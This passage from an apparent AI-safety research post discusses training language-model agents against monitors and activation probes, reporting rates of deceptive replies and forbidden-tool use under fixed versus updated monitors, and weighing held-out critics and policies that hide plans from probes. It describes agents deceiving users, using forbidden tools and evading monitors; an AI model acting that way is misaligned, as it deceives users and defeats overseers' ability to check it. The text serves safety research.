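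| Agent | Deceptive replies, fixed monitor | Deceptive replies, updated monitor | Use of forbidden tool, fixed monitor | Use of forbidden tool, updated monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.4% | 6.3% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.4% | 9.4% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.6% | 7.2% | 24.8% | 0.0% |

With another fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose again as the agents found explanations the monitor accepted. An updated monitor with 3 billion parameters controlled the 8-billion-parameter agent about as well as a monitor of the agent's size. But when Li and colleagues stopped the fixed checker from reasoning before its verdict, it rejected 87% of valid accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time.

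A white-box critic would have trouble copying this arrangement. Using a forbidden tool leaves a record that the monitor can quote and the checker can confirm. When a policy falsely denies a hidden goal, the transcript may contain nothing to quote, and developers can't retrain a probe unless someone knows which denials were lies. They could get labels from model organisms or from lies that later come to light, but the updated probe would then be best at catching the kinds of lies people had already discovered.

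Repeatedly retraining the probe may also do harm. Nanda worries more about retraining a probe every 100 steps than about training against a fixed one. A fixed probe puts pressure on one direction, and researchers may be able to find another afterward. Repeated retraining penalizes the policy for being readable by any probe of that kind. A commenter objected that if the policy's representations have shifted once and stayed readable, they may well do so again, so another round of retraining is no riskier than the first. Nanda replied that continued retraining would eventually make probing impossible.

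Li and colleagues' success doesn't settle this disagreement. Their agents could hide their use of the forbidden tool from a user, but not from a monitor that saw every action, so the lasting way to avoid the penalty was to stop using the tool. But a probe isn't guaranteed to detect a plan in the activations. The form of training also matters, because without gradients through the probe, the policy would mainly be pushed to change its outputs, however often the developer retrained the probe.

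### Keeping a critic out of training

Developers can also train against one critic and reserve another for testing. One commenter on Nanda's post sees keeping a held-out detector as the core of the case against training on internals. Developers who train on behavior can still check the written reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad signs disappear, they have nothing left to check.

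Nanda answered that activations can support many critics. If training defeats linear probes, more complex probes or activation oracles may still work, and a probe for one concept may keep working after the policy is trained against a probe for another. Nanda also questioned how much there is to protect, since developers don't yet have lie detectors that Nanda would trust for auditing. The commenter was more worried about incentives, and thought that a developer without a held-out detector to check for obfuscation would probably still use a technique that seemed to stop cheating, unless someone proved that it caused obfuscation.

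A held-out critic is useful only if it fails in different cases from the critic used in training. Wehner and Fritz's held-out probes had different training samples but the same design, layer and source of data. They are a good test of whether the policy has adapted to one probe's quirks, but they could easily miss a change that fools all such probes. A stronger test would use another layer, another kind of lie and a decoder as well as a probe.

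The critic also stops being held out if the developer uses its verdicts to choose which models to keep. Suppose a developer keeps producing deceptive policies, discards each one that the held-out critic flags, and starts again. If each policy has a 5% chance of going undetected by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts goes undetected is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer then releases a policy because the critic can't read it, even though no gradient passes through the critic. One precaution is to use the held-out critic rarely and to respond to an alarm by looking for the cause instead of just training another version.

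### A policy that knows it is read

Held-out critics offer less protection against a policy that hides its thoughts on purpose, because it could do this without ever receiving a critic's score. It could learn from published research that developers use probes, and conclude that its plans are more likely to succeed if its activations don't reveal them.

*AGI Ruin* makes the related argument that an AI system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, including about how much it understands, so they can't rely on its behavior to learn facts it might hide. Whether a policy could also deceive people through its activations depends on how much control it has over them. It can choose its words directly, but its activations follow from its weights and its context. To change them, it would have to process the same situation differently or write something that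 changed the context. A lasting change would have to come through training, for example if the policy behaved in ways that led training to reinforce the change.

The policy would also have to hide information from the critic without feedback. In GRPO, a policy tries several answers and training reinforces the ones that score best. A policy guessing at a critic it hasn't seen gets no such signal, and it still has to be able to use the information it is hiding. If it deliberately works around a critic, its activations may also contain information about that critic, which developers could look for. A policy that could predict critics well, or find out their verdicts, would face fewer of these obstacles.

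Neither SOLiD study tests this possibility. Their policies became evasive because training reinforced evasive answers, and the prompts did not mention a detector. A direct test could give otherwise identical policies true information about a probe, false information or none, keep the probe's scores out of training, and compare the probe's recall across the policies.
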